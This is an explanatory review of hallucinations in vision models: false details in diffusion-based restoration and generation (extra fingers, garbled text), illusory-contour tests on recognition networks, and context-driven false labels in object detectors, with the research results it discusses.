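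*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* distinguishes two kinds of false detail. People can often identify visible artifacts and unstable structures from the output alone, while plausible details look reasonable until someone compares them with the true image. Restoring the same measurement several times can reveal unstable structures, but not a false detail that appears every time.

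Kim and colleagues designed a detector that works without the true image. It takes the measurement and the output, filters fine noise from both, extracts features with a standard image network, and classifies the output as hallucinated or not. Such a detector can learn to recognise textures typical of a particular model's errors, as well as contradictions between the two images. The filter may remove very fine false details along with the noise, before the detector can assess them.

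Even with better training, a detector couldn't tell which edge is real in the two-pixel example, because it receives the same reading and the same restored output either way. At most, it could estimate how often such an edge is false. That estimate would still be a useful warning, but it comes from a prior, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as the restoration model.

A vision-language model could also judge an output without the original, but it would have to rely more on learned expectations. If both it and the restoration model have learned that desks usually have keyboards, it may accept a keyboard that the restoration model invented. Vision-language models also sometimes describe things that aren't in an image. With VHA, the same model writes the questions, supplies the answers and estimates their probabilities, so an early mistake can affect the later steps. The weak results for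 colours, edges and textures also call for caution, because a false lesion may differ from healthy tissue mainly in these features. Ryou and colleagues tested VHA on photographs, not medical scans.

A more practical option is to measure a model's errors before it goes into use. Kc and colleagues suggest doing this with sFRC, using complete scans as the reference. A hospital could then learn which body parts and scanning speeds produce the most errors, even though it couldn't check each new patient's image. But the measured rate would apply only to similar images. In their CT test, changing only the kernel raised the rate from 3.7% to 6.5%.

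## Why do image generators draw extra fingers and objects?

Image restoration starts from a measurement, but a generator that makes pictures of hands from random noise has none, so a sixth finger can't come from misreading a measurement or from the prior overriding it. If the generator was trained only on photographs of five-fingered hands, an accurate prior would give six-fingered hands a probability of zero. A generator that draws one has therefore either learned the prior inaccurately or sampled from it incorrectly. In the keyboard example, by contrast, the model added an object because it was common in the training data. A text prompt makes little difference, because a request for a picture of a hand doesn't call for a sixth finger.

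To generate a picture from scratch, a diffusion model starts from pure noise. As in restoration, it then repeatedly estimates the average clean picture behind the current noisy one and takes a small step towards it, at lower and lower noise levels. Each step follows the score, the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable:

score = (average clean picture − noisy picture) / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A stochastic sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step, while a deterministic sampler adds none.

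### A jump that networks smooth out

Suppose the training data are single numbers that cluster tightly around +1 and −1. They could stand for two kinds of picture with nothing in between. If each cluster is a bell curve with standard deviation s (its width), the probability of a value x is proportional to

e^(−(x − 1)²/2s²) + e^(−(x + 1)²/2s²)

The score is the slope of the logarithm of this probability:

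score(x) = (−x + tanh(x/s²)) / s²

The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 as its input passes through zero, so the score pushes x towards the nearer peak. Midway between the peaks, the score's slope is (1/s² − 1)/s², which is 9,900 for s = 0.1. The score jumps from about −94 at x = −0.02 to about +94 at x = 0.02.

Noise makes the jump gentler because it widens the clusters, replacing s² in the formula with s² + σ². The slope at the midpoint is about 11 when σ is 0.5 and 2,450 when σ is 0.1. The network therefore has to reproduce the steepest slopes only in the last few steps, when σ is small.

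A network that learns a gentler slope pushes values near the midpoint too weakly, and some of them stop between the peaks. The strength of the push matters because the ratio of the probability at a peak to the probability at the midpoint is e raised to the area under the score between them. For the true score, that ratio is about 2.6 × 10²¹, so in practice no sample would land at the midpoint. If the learned score were a tenth as strong everywhere between the peaks, the ratio would be only about 140.

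Aithal and colleagues call this error "mode interpolation", where a mode is a peak in the distribution. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3 with a width of 0.05, then drew 100 million samples. Some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. Fewer did so when the model had more training data or used more sampling steps. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 also left far fewer samples between the second and third clusters. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples fell between nearest neighbours, not diagonal ones.

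Replacing the network's score with the exact one eliminated the stray samples. The learned score was visibly smoother than the true one in roughly the last 20 of the 1,000 noise levels. These results are strong evidence that the smoothing caused the errors in this experiment.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, made the learned score smoother on purpose. They did this by penalising large network weights and, separately, by shrinking the training set. Both changes put more samples between the peaks. They also prove a lower bound on the probability density that a model gives to a point at distance δ from the data:

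p(x) ≥ C e^(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here S is the largest size of the score, L its steepest slope, and C the lowest density at the edge of the data. When S and L are small, the bound therefore guarantees some probability where there are no data. A steeper score only lowers this guaranteed minimum, so the bound doesn't prove that steepness removes the errors.

### From numbers to hands

In a third experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on black-and-white images divided into three columns. The first column held a triangle in half of the images, and the second and third held a square and a pentagon equally often. No training image contained two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did.

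If we average the pixels of a training image with a white square near the top and one with a white square near the bottom, we get two grey squares. An image with two white squares therefore isn't halfway between those images in the way that 1.5 is halfway between 1 and 2. The researchers argue that the network instead interpolates between its internal representations of images. When they plotted these representations in two dimensions using a method called t-SNE, the images with two squares lay between those with a high square and those with a low one. This evidence is only suggestive, because t-SNE keeps neighbours together but can distort distances.

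They then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and it generated hands with extra or missing fingers. These hands were large and in full view, so the common explanation that hands in ordinary photographs are often small or partly hidden can't fully explain the errors. The experiment doesn't establish that interpolation caused them, though. Nobody has a formula for the true score of hand photographs, so the researchers couldn't substitute it for the learned score as they did with the numbers. They attribute the errors to interpolation mainly because a hand with six fingers resembles an image with two squares.

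### Correct parts in the wrong combination

Generated road signs often contain well-formed letters that don't spell words. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to diffusion models' tendency to generate each part of an image mostly from that part's own pixels.

The first test used pictures of rows of parentheses, each with an even number of opening parentheses and an even number of closing ones. In a row of four, any three parentheses can appear in any combination, and all three are needed to determine the fourth. A network that looks at only one or two parentheses at a time therefore can't detect the rule.

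A U-Net trained on half of the 128 valid rows of eight symbols soon learned to draw clear parentheses, but about half the rows it drew broke the rule, as random rows would. It eventually reproduced many of its training rows exactly, though a quarter of its output still broke the rule. When trained on 5% of the 32,768 valid rows of 16 symbols, the U-Net never did better than chance.

The second test used images of four handwritten digits in which the top pair had the same sum as the bottom pair, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 obey this rule, and the researchers trained the models on 470 of them. The U-Net obeyed the rule in 20.6% of its images, and a diffusion transformer in about 90%. But the transformer had mostly memorised examples instead of learning addition. Nearly all the correct images repeated combinations from the training set, and fewer than 0.5% showed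 one of the 200 valid combinations left out of training. Four random digits would form one of those 200 combinations 2% of the time.

Lu and colleagues measured how locally each network worked with the local dependency ratio:

ratio = squared sensitivity of a region's output to that region's input / squared sensitivity of the same output to the whole input

The top-left digit takes up a quarter of the image, but the U-Net's ratio for it stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio also started high, then fell at about the time its accuracy rose. Even a good model should have a fairly high ratio, because the noise on a digit is easiest to recognise in the digit's own pixels. The fall in the transformer's ratio is therefore better evidence than the high value alone.

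Both networks could combine information from the whole image, so their architecture didn't force them to work locally. Lu and colleagues attribute the bias to training. If any two symbols are statistically independent, a network can make quick progress by learning each symbol separately. They show mathematically that a small network does this early in training under the even-number rule. In the second test, however, the digits aren't fully independent. Two zeros on top occur in 1 of the 670 valid combinations (0.15%), but would occur 0.67% of the time if the digits were independent. The U-Net made poor use of clues like this.

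Interpolation and local generation produce different errors. Suppose the only valid images are two matching pixels, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Interpolation gives something like (0, 0), a grey that never occurs in valid images. Local generation gives (1, −1), where each pixel has a valid value but the two don't match. A model that treated the pixels separately could learn a perfectly steep score for each one and still produce mismatched pairs half the time.

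A crisp sixth finger on a well-drawn hand looks more like the mismatched pair than like interpolation, unless the interpolation happens inside the network, as Aithal and colleagues suggest. Their hand experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If local generation is the cause, the rest of the picture has too little influence on each part, unlike in the keyboard example, where the rest of the scene had a strong influence.

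### Counting the errors

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the errors on three image sets of increasing difficulty. The first had simple shapes and the second had a mug, an apple and a clock on a table, with at most one object of each kind. The third had 5,050 photographs of hands with five fingers. They trained a model on each set, generated as many images as the set contained, and used other networks to count the objects or fingers. They also counted missing fingers and empty tables as errors, so their error rates include omissions as well as fabrications.

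For hands, they first excluded images too blurred or deformed to count. The last column below gives the error rate among the remaining hands, calculated from their figures.

| Sampler and steps | Shapes, wrong count | Objects, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands, impossible to count | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, first-order, 25 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
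| Deterministic, first-order, 100 | 2.3% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| Deterministic, second-order, 50 | 2.9% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| Stochastic, 1,000 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that extra steps reduce counting errors for shapes and objects but tend to increase them for hands. They also conclude that a second-order sampler, which calculates each step more precisely, increases errors for hands at 25 and 50 steps. Much of the increase for hands may come from calculating the error rate over all images, including those with hands too unclear to count. With the first-order sampler, going from 25 to 100 steps raised the share of all images with the wrong number of fingers from 13.0% to 14.6%. But the extra steps also made many more hands clear enough to count, and the error rate among those hands hardly changed.

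Standard quality scores also measure these errors poorly. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that a recognition network extracts from generated and real images. FID had correlations above 0.88 with the share of hands too damaged to count, but its linear correlation with counting errors was positive for the tabletop objects and negative for hands. A generator can therefore improve its FID while drawing the wrong number of fingers.

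### Why fresh noise helps

The stochastic sampler had the lowest error rates on all three sets, but it took at least ten times as many steps as the deterministic ones. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) checked whether the number of steps explains the difference. They trained one network on 25 clusters in a grid and drew samples with DDPM, a stochastic sampler, and DDIM, a deterministic one. They counted a sample as an interpolation if it lay more than five widths from every cluster but close to a line between two of them. DDIM produced more interpolations than DDPM at every number of steps they tried, so the difference can't come from DDIM skipping steps. DDIM also made more errors than DDPM with a network trained on images of triangles.

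They explain the difference by dividing the process into two stages. Both samplers first move quickly onto the line between the two nearest peaks, then move along it. The score pushes values away from the midpoint, but only very weakly near it, so a deterministic sampler may run out of time before it reaches a peak. Fresh noise can knock a value away from the midpoint.

In the two-peak example with s = 0.1, suppose the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the current value is 0.1. A deterministic sampler that follows the exact score ends at about 0.50, five widths short of the peak at +1. A stochastic sampler ends at about 0.72 on average, and more than 99% of the time it finishes within five widths of a peak.

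Ashiq and colleagues dispute the claim that smoothing alone causes interpolation, because their main proofs assume an exact score. But they also note that, in theory, both samplers have the same distribution of values at every noise level. With an exact score and small enough steps, both samplers should therefore produce equally few stray samples. In the example, only about 3 in 10 million values would lie within 0.1 of the midpoint at that stage. Their theory explains why a deterministic sampler can't recover once a value is near the midpoint, but something else has to bring the value there.

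An error in the learned score could do that, which would fit Aithal and colleagues' finding that the exact score removed the stray samples. Ashiq and colleagues prove that some score errors make the midpoint attract values instead of repelling them, while others make escape easier, so the direction of the error matters as well as its size. If the error is small enough, fresh noise still lets values escape. The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Adding a few stochastic steps near the end of a deterministic run reduced the number of interpolations.

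### Filtering out faulty images

At every step, a diffusion model's output implies an estimate of the finished image. For a normal sample this estimate settles down before the end, but for a stray sample it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues turned this difference into a filter that discards samples whose estimates vary too much over a chosen range of steps:

trajectory variance = average of (estimate at each step − mean estimate)²

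| Data | Faulty samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in a grid of clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The test on hands used 40 faulty images and 88 good ones. At these rates, the filter would leave 8 faulty hands and about 71 good ones, so about one in ten of the remaining images would still be faulty. The filter might also miss errors such as the mismatched pair (1, −1), because each part could settle on a normal value early.

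Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, looked for a sign of error in the finished image instead. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways it can change slightly and still be an image the model would normally produce. If an image has two pixels that always match, they can only brighten or darken together, so the dimension is 1. The researchers suggest that a model draws faulty hands where it has learned too many kinds of variation, such as in the number of fingers.

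The model's error in removing noise gives an estimate of this dimension. Suppose two pixels match in every normal image, and a little noise is added to one of these images. The model can detect noise that makes the pixels differ, but not noise that brightens both equally, because the result is another normal image. Its squared error in estimating the noise therefore grows with the number of directions in which an image can vary and still be normal.

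The researchers generated 128 hands and asked people to label the faulty ones. The estimated dimension separated faulty hands from good ones better than trajectory variance did, even though the researchers had chosen the best range of steps for trajectory variance. They also slightly changed the starting noise of each image, 32 times per image, and found that faulty hands tended to change more. This method also worked slightly better than trajectory variance, but it required generating every image many times.

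### Correcting the generator

A filter discards faulty images after the model makes them. Three of the research groups instead changed the training or sampling so that the model makes fewer faulty images.

Intrinsic Quenching, a method from Sobieski and colleagues, adjusts the last part of sampling to lower the image's estimated dimension. They apply it only to images whose estimate is above a threshold. Their theory shows that this correction also moves samples towards peaks in the model's distribution, which fits the interpolation account. So the method's success doesn't prove that extra dimensions caused the errors, since moving towards a peak could be enough to reduce them.

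Bhosale and colleagues change the training by adding a penalty when the score appears too gentle. Their network also predicts how variable the slightly cleaner image at the next step will be, which gives a rough estimate of how steep the score is. The penalty is strongest at low noise, where the jumps between peaks are sharpest. Errors increased again when the penalty was too strong.

Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate each hand together with a mask, a plain outline of the hand's shape. The mask shows how many fingers there are but leaves out skin and lighting, so it may help the model make the parts of the hand fit together.

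The table shows the results for hands. The rates for masks include only counting errors, while the other groups also counted malformed fingers.

| Remedy | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic Quenching | 29.3% | 9.0% |
| Steeper score, model that generates pixels | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Steeper score, model that generates a compressed image | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Masks, second-order sampler with 50 steps | 16.0% | 9.7% |

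Intrinsic Quenching roughly halved the error rate on human faces, from 8.2% to 4.2%. On animal faces the rate fell only from 6.9% to 5.9%, which could be due to chance. With the masks, fewer hands were damaged or had the wrong number of fingers, but the FID worsened from 23.4 to 32.1. The results for a steeper score are less certain than they appear in the table, because Bhosale and colleagues report two quite different starting rates for the same type of model trained on the same collection of hands. In the other comparison, the rate on hands fell from 11.0% to 5.0%.

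Their tests on playing cards and chessboards help separate the two explanations. One program checked generated images of four cards for errors such as the wrong number of symbols for a card's value, and another checked whether generated chess positions were legal. With the pixel-based model, a steeper score cut card errors from 22.4% to 2.3%, but the share of illegal chess positions fell only from 71.0% to 56.0%.

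Many of the rules for a card apply only to that card, while a legal chess position depends on pieces all over the board. If weak coordination between distant parts is part of the problem, a steeper score should help less with chess. But chess also has far more possible images, so the comparison doesn't establish whether weak coordination contributes.

Faulty images can cause further errors if they become training data. When Aithal and colleagues repeatedly trained new models on the previous model's output, the share of images with duplicate shapes grew exponentially. Filtering the images by trajectory variance slowed the growth. In a similar experiment with playing cards, Bhosale and colleagues added only the valid generated cards to the original training data, and the error rate fell from 8.0% to 1.1% over six rounds. This depended on a program that could recognise every invalid card, and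 nobody has a complete set of rules for checking ordinary photographs in the same way.

### What small data sets can tell us about commercial generators

Four of the research groups tested models on images of triangles, squares and pentagons. Their error rates before any correction vary enormously.

| Research group | Images with errors |
|---|---|
| Aithal and colleagues | About 5% |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.6 to 3.8%, depending on the sampler |
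| Sobieski and colleagues | 25.8% |
| Bhosale and colleagues | 29.5% for a pixel-based model, 7.2% for a compressed one |

Some of the variation comes from differing definitions. For example, Bhosale and colleagues also count shapes in the wrong part of the image. The networks, training and samplers differ too. Because rates vary this much on a nearly identical toy problem, a rate from one small model can't predict how often a commercial generator will draw extra fingers.

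The general patterns may carry over better than the rates. Fu and colleagues used ten prompts to generate 5,050 images of hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model trained on a large, varied collection. Changing the sampler's number of steps and precision affected its counting errors much as it had in their small hand model. Quality scores were again closely related to damaged hands but only weakly to the number of fingers.

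Sobieski and colleagues tried their correction on Stable Diffusion XL, an older text-to-image model. The error rate fell from 77.1% to 53.1%, based on three people's judgments of 64 images. The researchers had searched for a prompt that produced clear errors, so 77.1% isn't the model's usual error rate. They also found no single setting that worked for every image. A high dimension can indicate an extra finger in a collection of plain hand photographs, but in a varied collection it may only reflect an elaborate background.

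Both of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and neither test shows how often generators on sale in 2026 make such errors. A useful measurement would need to use ordinary prompts chosen in advance and count damaged hands separately from clear hands with the wrong number of fingers. Otherwise, a generator that draws more clearly could appear to make more counting errors because people can count the fingers on more of its hands.

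## Do recognition networks see contours that are not there?

A recognition network outputs a label rather than an image, so researchers have to look for invented edges in its decisions or internal activity. They do this using illusions in which people see an edge where the brightness doesn't change.

The Kanizsa square, devised by the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, consists of four black discs, each with a quarter cut out. When the cuts face inwards, people see a white square lying on top of four whole discs. The square seems to have sharp edges and looks brighter than its surroundings, although the space between the discs is uniformly white. People see no square when the cuts face outwards.

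Scientific American's *The Reality of Illusory Contours* explains the illusion as an inference. The picture is more likely to show an opaque square covering four discs than four cut discs that happen to line up. The illusory square vanishes on a background of misaligned bricks, which an opaque square would hide. But it also vanishes when the discs differ from the background only in texture, although the same inference would apply. The illusion therefore depends on which edges the visual system can process, as well as on what is likely.

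An abutting grating consists of two sets of parallel lines that meet with a shift of half the line spacing. People see a continuous edge where the lines stop, but a standard edge detector doesn't find it. The line ends do mark the boundary, so if they trace the outline of a 6, a network that doesn't recognise the 6 has missed something in the picture. The Kanizsa square is a better test of whether a network sees an edge without local evidence, because the gaps between its discs are empty.

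Recordings from animals show that illusory edges affect early visual areas. *Abutting Grating Illusion* (Fan and Zeng, 2022) cites studies in which about a third of neurons in V2, the second visual area, responded to these edges, but only a very small share of those in V1, the first, did. The responses in V2 were stronger and came earlier, so V2 may be sending the signal back to V1. *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition* (Toosi and Miller, 2024) cites an experiment in mice in which feedback connections helped cause the activity.

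### Two tests with opposite answers

Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, tested AlexNet, a feedforward image classifier, meaning that information passes through it once, from input to output. They replaced its last layer with a single unit and trained that unit on complete rectangles to tell fat ones from thin ones. The network could also sort illusory rectangles, where only cut discs at the corners suggest the shape.

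To find out which pixels the decisions depended on, the researchers used classification images, a method from research on human vision. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Add random brightness noise to every pixel and record whether the answer is "fat" or "thin".
2. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
3. Subtract the average noise behind the "thin" answers from the average noise behind the "fat" ones.

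If a pixel has no effect on the answer, its noise averages out to about zero. When people do this task, the pixels along the illusory edges stand out, although those parts of the picture are empty. These pixels didn't stand out for the network, which relied instead on the orientation of the discs.

Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, looked inside the network instead. Closure is the human tendency to see fragments as one complete figure. The researchers used complete triangles, "aligned" triangles with the middle of each side missing, and "disordered" ones whose corners also pointed the wrong way. They compared the lists of numbers that these pictures produced near the end of a classifier called Inception:

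closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 would give a closure of 0.2. The complete triangle always differed from the fragments in position and orientation, so overlapping pixels couldn't explain the result.

| Network | Closure effect |
|---|---|
| Trained on photographs with correct labels | Clear, and stronger when the gaps were shorter |
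| Trained on photographs with random labels | Weaker |
| Untrained | Weaker |
| Trained on photographs with their pixels shuffled | None |
| Trained on white noise | None |

A small network without local connections also showed no closure after training on photographs, while a comparable network with local connections showed closure. Kim and colleagues conclude that closure needn't be innate, since it can emerge from learning to classify natural images.

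Both groups can be right about their networks. Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers, a count of the corners that point towards the middle and a count of those that don't. Complete and aligned triangles both give (3, 0), while a disordered one gives (0, 3), so the closure score is 1, the maximum. But this network doesn't use the gaps, so noise there would never change its output and its classification image would show no illusory edges.

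Kim and colleagues argue that Baker's group went too far in saying that networks don't perceive illusory contours, because people may also fill gaps in an abstract representation instead of drawing a line. But their own measure can't show that a network fills the gaps, because correctly oriented corners could produce the similarity they measured, as Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours in a recurrent neural network*. Closure was also weaker in Inception's earlier layers, and in a small network it appeared only in the layer just before the output. A feedforward network can't send information from such late layers back to the layers that represent edges.

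### Sending the prior back to early layers

Pang and colleagues added that route. In their three-layer network, each higher layer predicts the activity of the layer below, an arrangement called predictive coding. The network updates its activity repeatedly:

new activity = β × input from below + λ × prediction from above + (1 − β − λ) × old activity − α × correction

The correction changes each layer so that it predicts the layer below more accurately. The main experiments used β = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. Suppose a unit that represents an edge in the gap gets an input of 0 from below and a prediction of 1 from above. If these stay fixed and we ignore the correction, the unit's activity settles at 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or a third, so it signals a faint edge without local evidence. With λ = 0, its activity falls to zero.

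The researchers first trained the network to reconstruct small photographs. They then trained it to tell real squares from cut discs turned in random directions, excluding cases where all four discs faced inwards or outwards. The table shows the average probability that each network gave to "square".

| Network | Real square | Discs facing inwards | Discs facing outwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three feedforward networks | 0.999 | 0.002 to 0.003 | 0.002 |
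| Predictive coding, first step | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Predictive coding, after 100 steps | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.201 |

Feedback made the network much more likely to classify the illusion as a square. Part of the increase wasn't specific to the illusion, because the probability also rose, to 0.201, for discs facing outwards, where people see no square.

The network can also turn its internal activity back into an image. In these reconstructions, the inside of the illusory square differed in brightness from the outside by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in human vision, the inside was lighter when the discs were dark and darker when they were light. The difference was 5 to 10 times as large as when the discs faced outwards or in random directions, but the illusory square was still very faint, since a real square gives a difference of 0.3 to 0.6.

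Removing the prediction from higher layers (λ) eliminated the illusion, while removing the correction (α) strengthened the false brightness. The correction keeps the network's activity close to its input, rather like the pull towards the measurement in a restoration sampler. When the researchers trained the network only on squares and discs instead of photographs, it responded the same way whether the discs faced inwards or outwards. The illusion therefore required both a prior learned from natural images and feedback to apply it.

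Pang and colleagues also added feedback to VGG, a deeper network, using settings that had favoured the illusion in the small one. The brightness difference appeared, then faded after more steps. They hadn't trained VGG's connections for repeated updates, which may be why the effect didn't last.

Toosi and Miller added no new connections or training. They used ResNet50, a feedforward classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Their procedure borrows the backward pass that normally adjusts a network's weights during training:

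1. Pass the Kanizsa square through the network.
2. Calculate an error, such as the difference from the network's initial response to the picture.
3. Send the error backwards and use it to adjust the activity in early layers, leaving the weights alone.
4. Repeat.

Within 40 rounds, patterns resembling edges appeared where people see the square. The same procedure was then applied to Rubin's vase, which people can see as a vase or two faces. A network trained on objects produced vase-like patterns, while one of the same design trained on faces produced face-like patterns. The training data therefore affected what the procedure added. The paper shows only example pictures, and does not measure how often the patterns appear or test discs that face outwards.

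If these examples are typical, a network can store a prior in its weights that doesn't show up in its normal output. The same weights added an edge only when the procedure let them change early activity. Toosi and Miller (2024) argue in *Illusions as features* that such illusions are a by-product of efficient vision and shouldn't count as mistakes. Even a useful illusion can be a fabrication if a system presents the added edge as part of the picture.

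Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, found that feedforward networks, which have no feedback, can link separate edge fragments into one contour much as people do. The important features were a gradual increase, from layer to layer, in the area each unit covers and a preference for fairly straight contours. The task involved grouping real fragments, so the result doesn't show that these networks add an edge to an empty gap.

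### Recognising shapes from line ends

Fan and Zeng converted 160 silhouettes of objects into abutting gratings and showed them to 109 publicly available classifiers. With 16 categories, guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Most classifiers scored at or near that level in all 24 combinations of line direction and spacing, and only five scored above 20% in any of them.

People did far better. On the easiest silhouettes, those with horizontal lines 4 pixels apart, all three people tested scored above 75%, the average for people shown the original silhouettes. Each of the study's 24 participants saw only one combination of line direction and spacing. Participants had unlimited time, and most were the researchers' colleagues.

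Fan and Zeng conclude that this ability doesn't follow directly from the statistics of natural images, since most of the classifiers had learned from photographs. This conclusion is compatible with the closure results if photographs are necessary but not sufficient for these effects. Feedback also isn't the only way to improve, since three of the five best classifiers had trained on images distorted by other neural networks, a technique called DeepAugment. One of the three was a ResNet50 with an early filter that responded strongly to line ends, much like cells in the visual cortex that may help produce illusory edges.

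Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a network called ICPNet for this task in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*. It has feedback, a first stage that processes the image at several scales, and an attention module, and it was also given extra training in edge detection. They trained it on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on digits made from gratings, where guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The table averages their results over four line directions. The figures for people come from Fan and Zeng's study.

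| Line spacing, pixels | People | No feedback | Feedback added | Several scales also added | Full ICPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 24.0% | 26.8% | 17.2% | 74.3% |
| 6 | Not tested | 35.6% | 43.4% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 23.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | Not tested | 16.8% | 24.5% | 88.6% | 96.5% |
| 12 | Not tested | 14.2% | 15.9% | 11.8% | 34.8% |
| 14 | Not tested | 13.5% | 26.5% | 83.4% | 88.2% |

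Standard networks mostly scored near 10%. The researchers report an average of 89.39% for ICPNet, but this leaves out spacings of 8 and 12 pixels, where it did worst. The average over all six spacings is about 73%. Feedback improved scores modestly, while the multi-scale first stage produced the largest jump, at spacings of 6, 10 and 14 pixels. The researchers tested that stage only in a network that already had feedback, so we can't tell how well it would work without it.

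Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores at some spacings to a perceptual bias in the network, but the way the network samples pixels could also explain them. Suppose horizontal lines repeat every 6 pixels. If the lines inside the digit fall on rows 0, 6 and 12, those in the background fall on rows 3, 9 and 15. The first stage moves across the image two pixels at a time, so it can treat even and odd rows differently. It could then separate the digit from the background as if they had different textures, without detecting the illusory edge. At spacings of 4, 8 and 12, both sets of lines fall on even rows, so this cue disappears. The study's tests don't rule this explanation out. Randomly shifting the digits within each image by odd numbers of pixels could help test it.

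### Does activity along an edge count as seeing it?

A network can show activity along an illusory edge without having learned to do so. Fan and Zeng examined the early layers of five versions of ResNet50, including one with random weights. After a step that keeps only the largest value in each small area, all five had activity along the illusory outline of a bottle, even the random network, which couldn't recognise a bottle. Untrained networks also produced a weak closure effect, so researchers need to compare a trained network with an untrained one before crediting the effect to a learned prior.

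Pang and colleagues' reconstructions differ in brightness depending on whether the discs face inwards or outwards. Both pictures contain the same parts, so this difference is stronger evidence than a single image with a visible edge. But a reconstruction shows only what a decoder can recover from the network's activity, and the network may not use all of that information to make its decision. Asking a vision-language model what it sees wouldn't settle the question either, because it could repeat a description of the illusion learned from text.

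Fan and Zeng consider it almost impossible to be certain that a model sees an illusory contour. They suggest a standard from a 1988 study of cats: an animal should succeed where people see the contour and fail where people don't. ICPNet doesn't yet meet the first half of that standard. At a spacing of 8 pixels, it recognised fewer than half of the digits, while people recognised nearly all of them.

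## Does scene context make detectors and depth models report absent things?

An object detector takes a photograph and returns boxes, each with a label such as "cup" and a score. The rest of the scene can affect those labels through the features the detector computes. In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer below, so each value depends on a larger area of the photograph than the values below it. After five layers of 3 by 3 filters that each move two positions at a time, one value depends on an area 63 pixels wide, and most detectors have far more layers. Many detectors also pool the features inside a rectangle, which usually includes some background.

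A network can improve its training score by treating that background as evidence, as in the earlier keyboard calculation, because some objects tend to appear together. In *Seeing without Looking*, Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar (2019) counted which objects do so in COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Baseball bats, gloves and balls often appear together, while sports equipment and food rarely do.

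Sun and Jacobs (2017), in *Seeing What Is Not There*, trained a network on street photographs with a black rectangle over each curb ramp, the slope that lets wheelchair users cross a road. The network learned to predict where a ramp should be from the surroundings alone. Sun and Jacobs wanted to find crossings that lack ramps, so they kept the network's context score separate from an ordinary detector's score. A high context score with no detection suggests a missing ramp. A detector that combines both kinds of evidence into one score could instead report a ramp where there is none.

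### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some COCO photographs and pasted them into others at many positions. An elephant in a living room often went undetected, and in one position the detector labelled it a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and some books it had previously found, and relabel a chair as a couch. In a picture of hot dogs, adding a keyboard led the detector to report a couch in the space under the table.

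An elephant in a living room may be an unfair test, because the training photographs may never have combined the two, so the researchers also copied objects within a single photograph. When they placed a copy of a cow with its foot near a television, the detector labelled the foot "remote". It labelled the bottom of a partly hidden plant "handbag" or "cup" when a person's hand was nearby. Co-occurrence would favour these labels. But the detector mislabelled a small shape that was really there, rather than reporting a remote control on an empty patch of floor.

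The researchers then measured how often a pasted object changed the detector's other boxes in 29 photographs. By a fairly loose standard of agreement, this happened at 20.6% of positions. When they excluded positions where the pasted object overlapped an original one, the figure was 4.5%. A pasted object can therefore change the boxes of objects it doesn't overlap, but this is much less common than changes caused by covering something up. Both figures include lost and altered boxes as well as false ones.

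Some effects far from a pasted object may not depend on knowledge of scenes. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes and keep only the one with the highest score. If a pasted object hides that box, the detector can keep a previously rejected box with a different label, and that can change which other boxes it keeps.

Another test, on a detector called YOLOv3, used a partly visible cat that the detector had labelled a zebra.

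| Pixels left in the picture | Label |
|---|---|
| All of them | Zebra |
| Only those inside the cat's box | Zebra |
| Only the cat | Cat |
| The cat, with random noise outside the box | Dog |

Co-occurrence can't explain the last label, because dogs don't commonly appear in random noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues think most of the errors they found come from interference, in which features from the background mix with those of the object.

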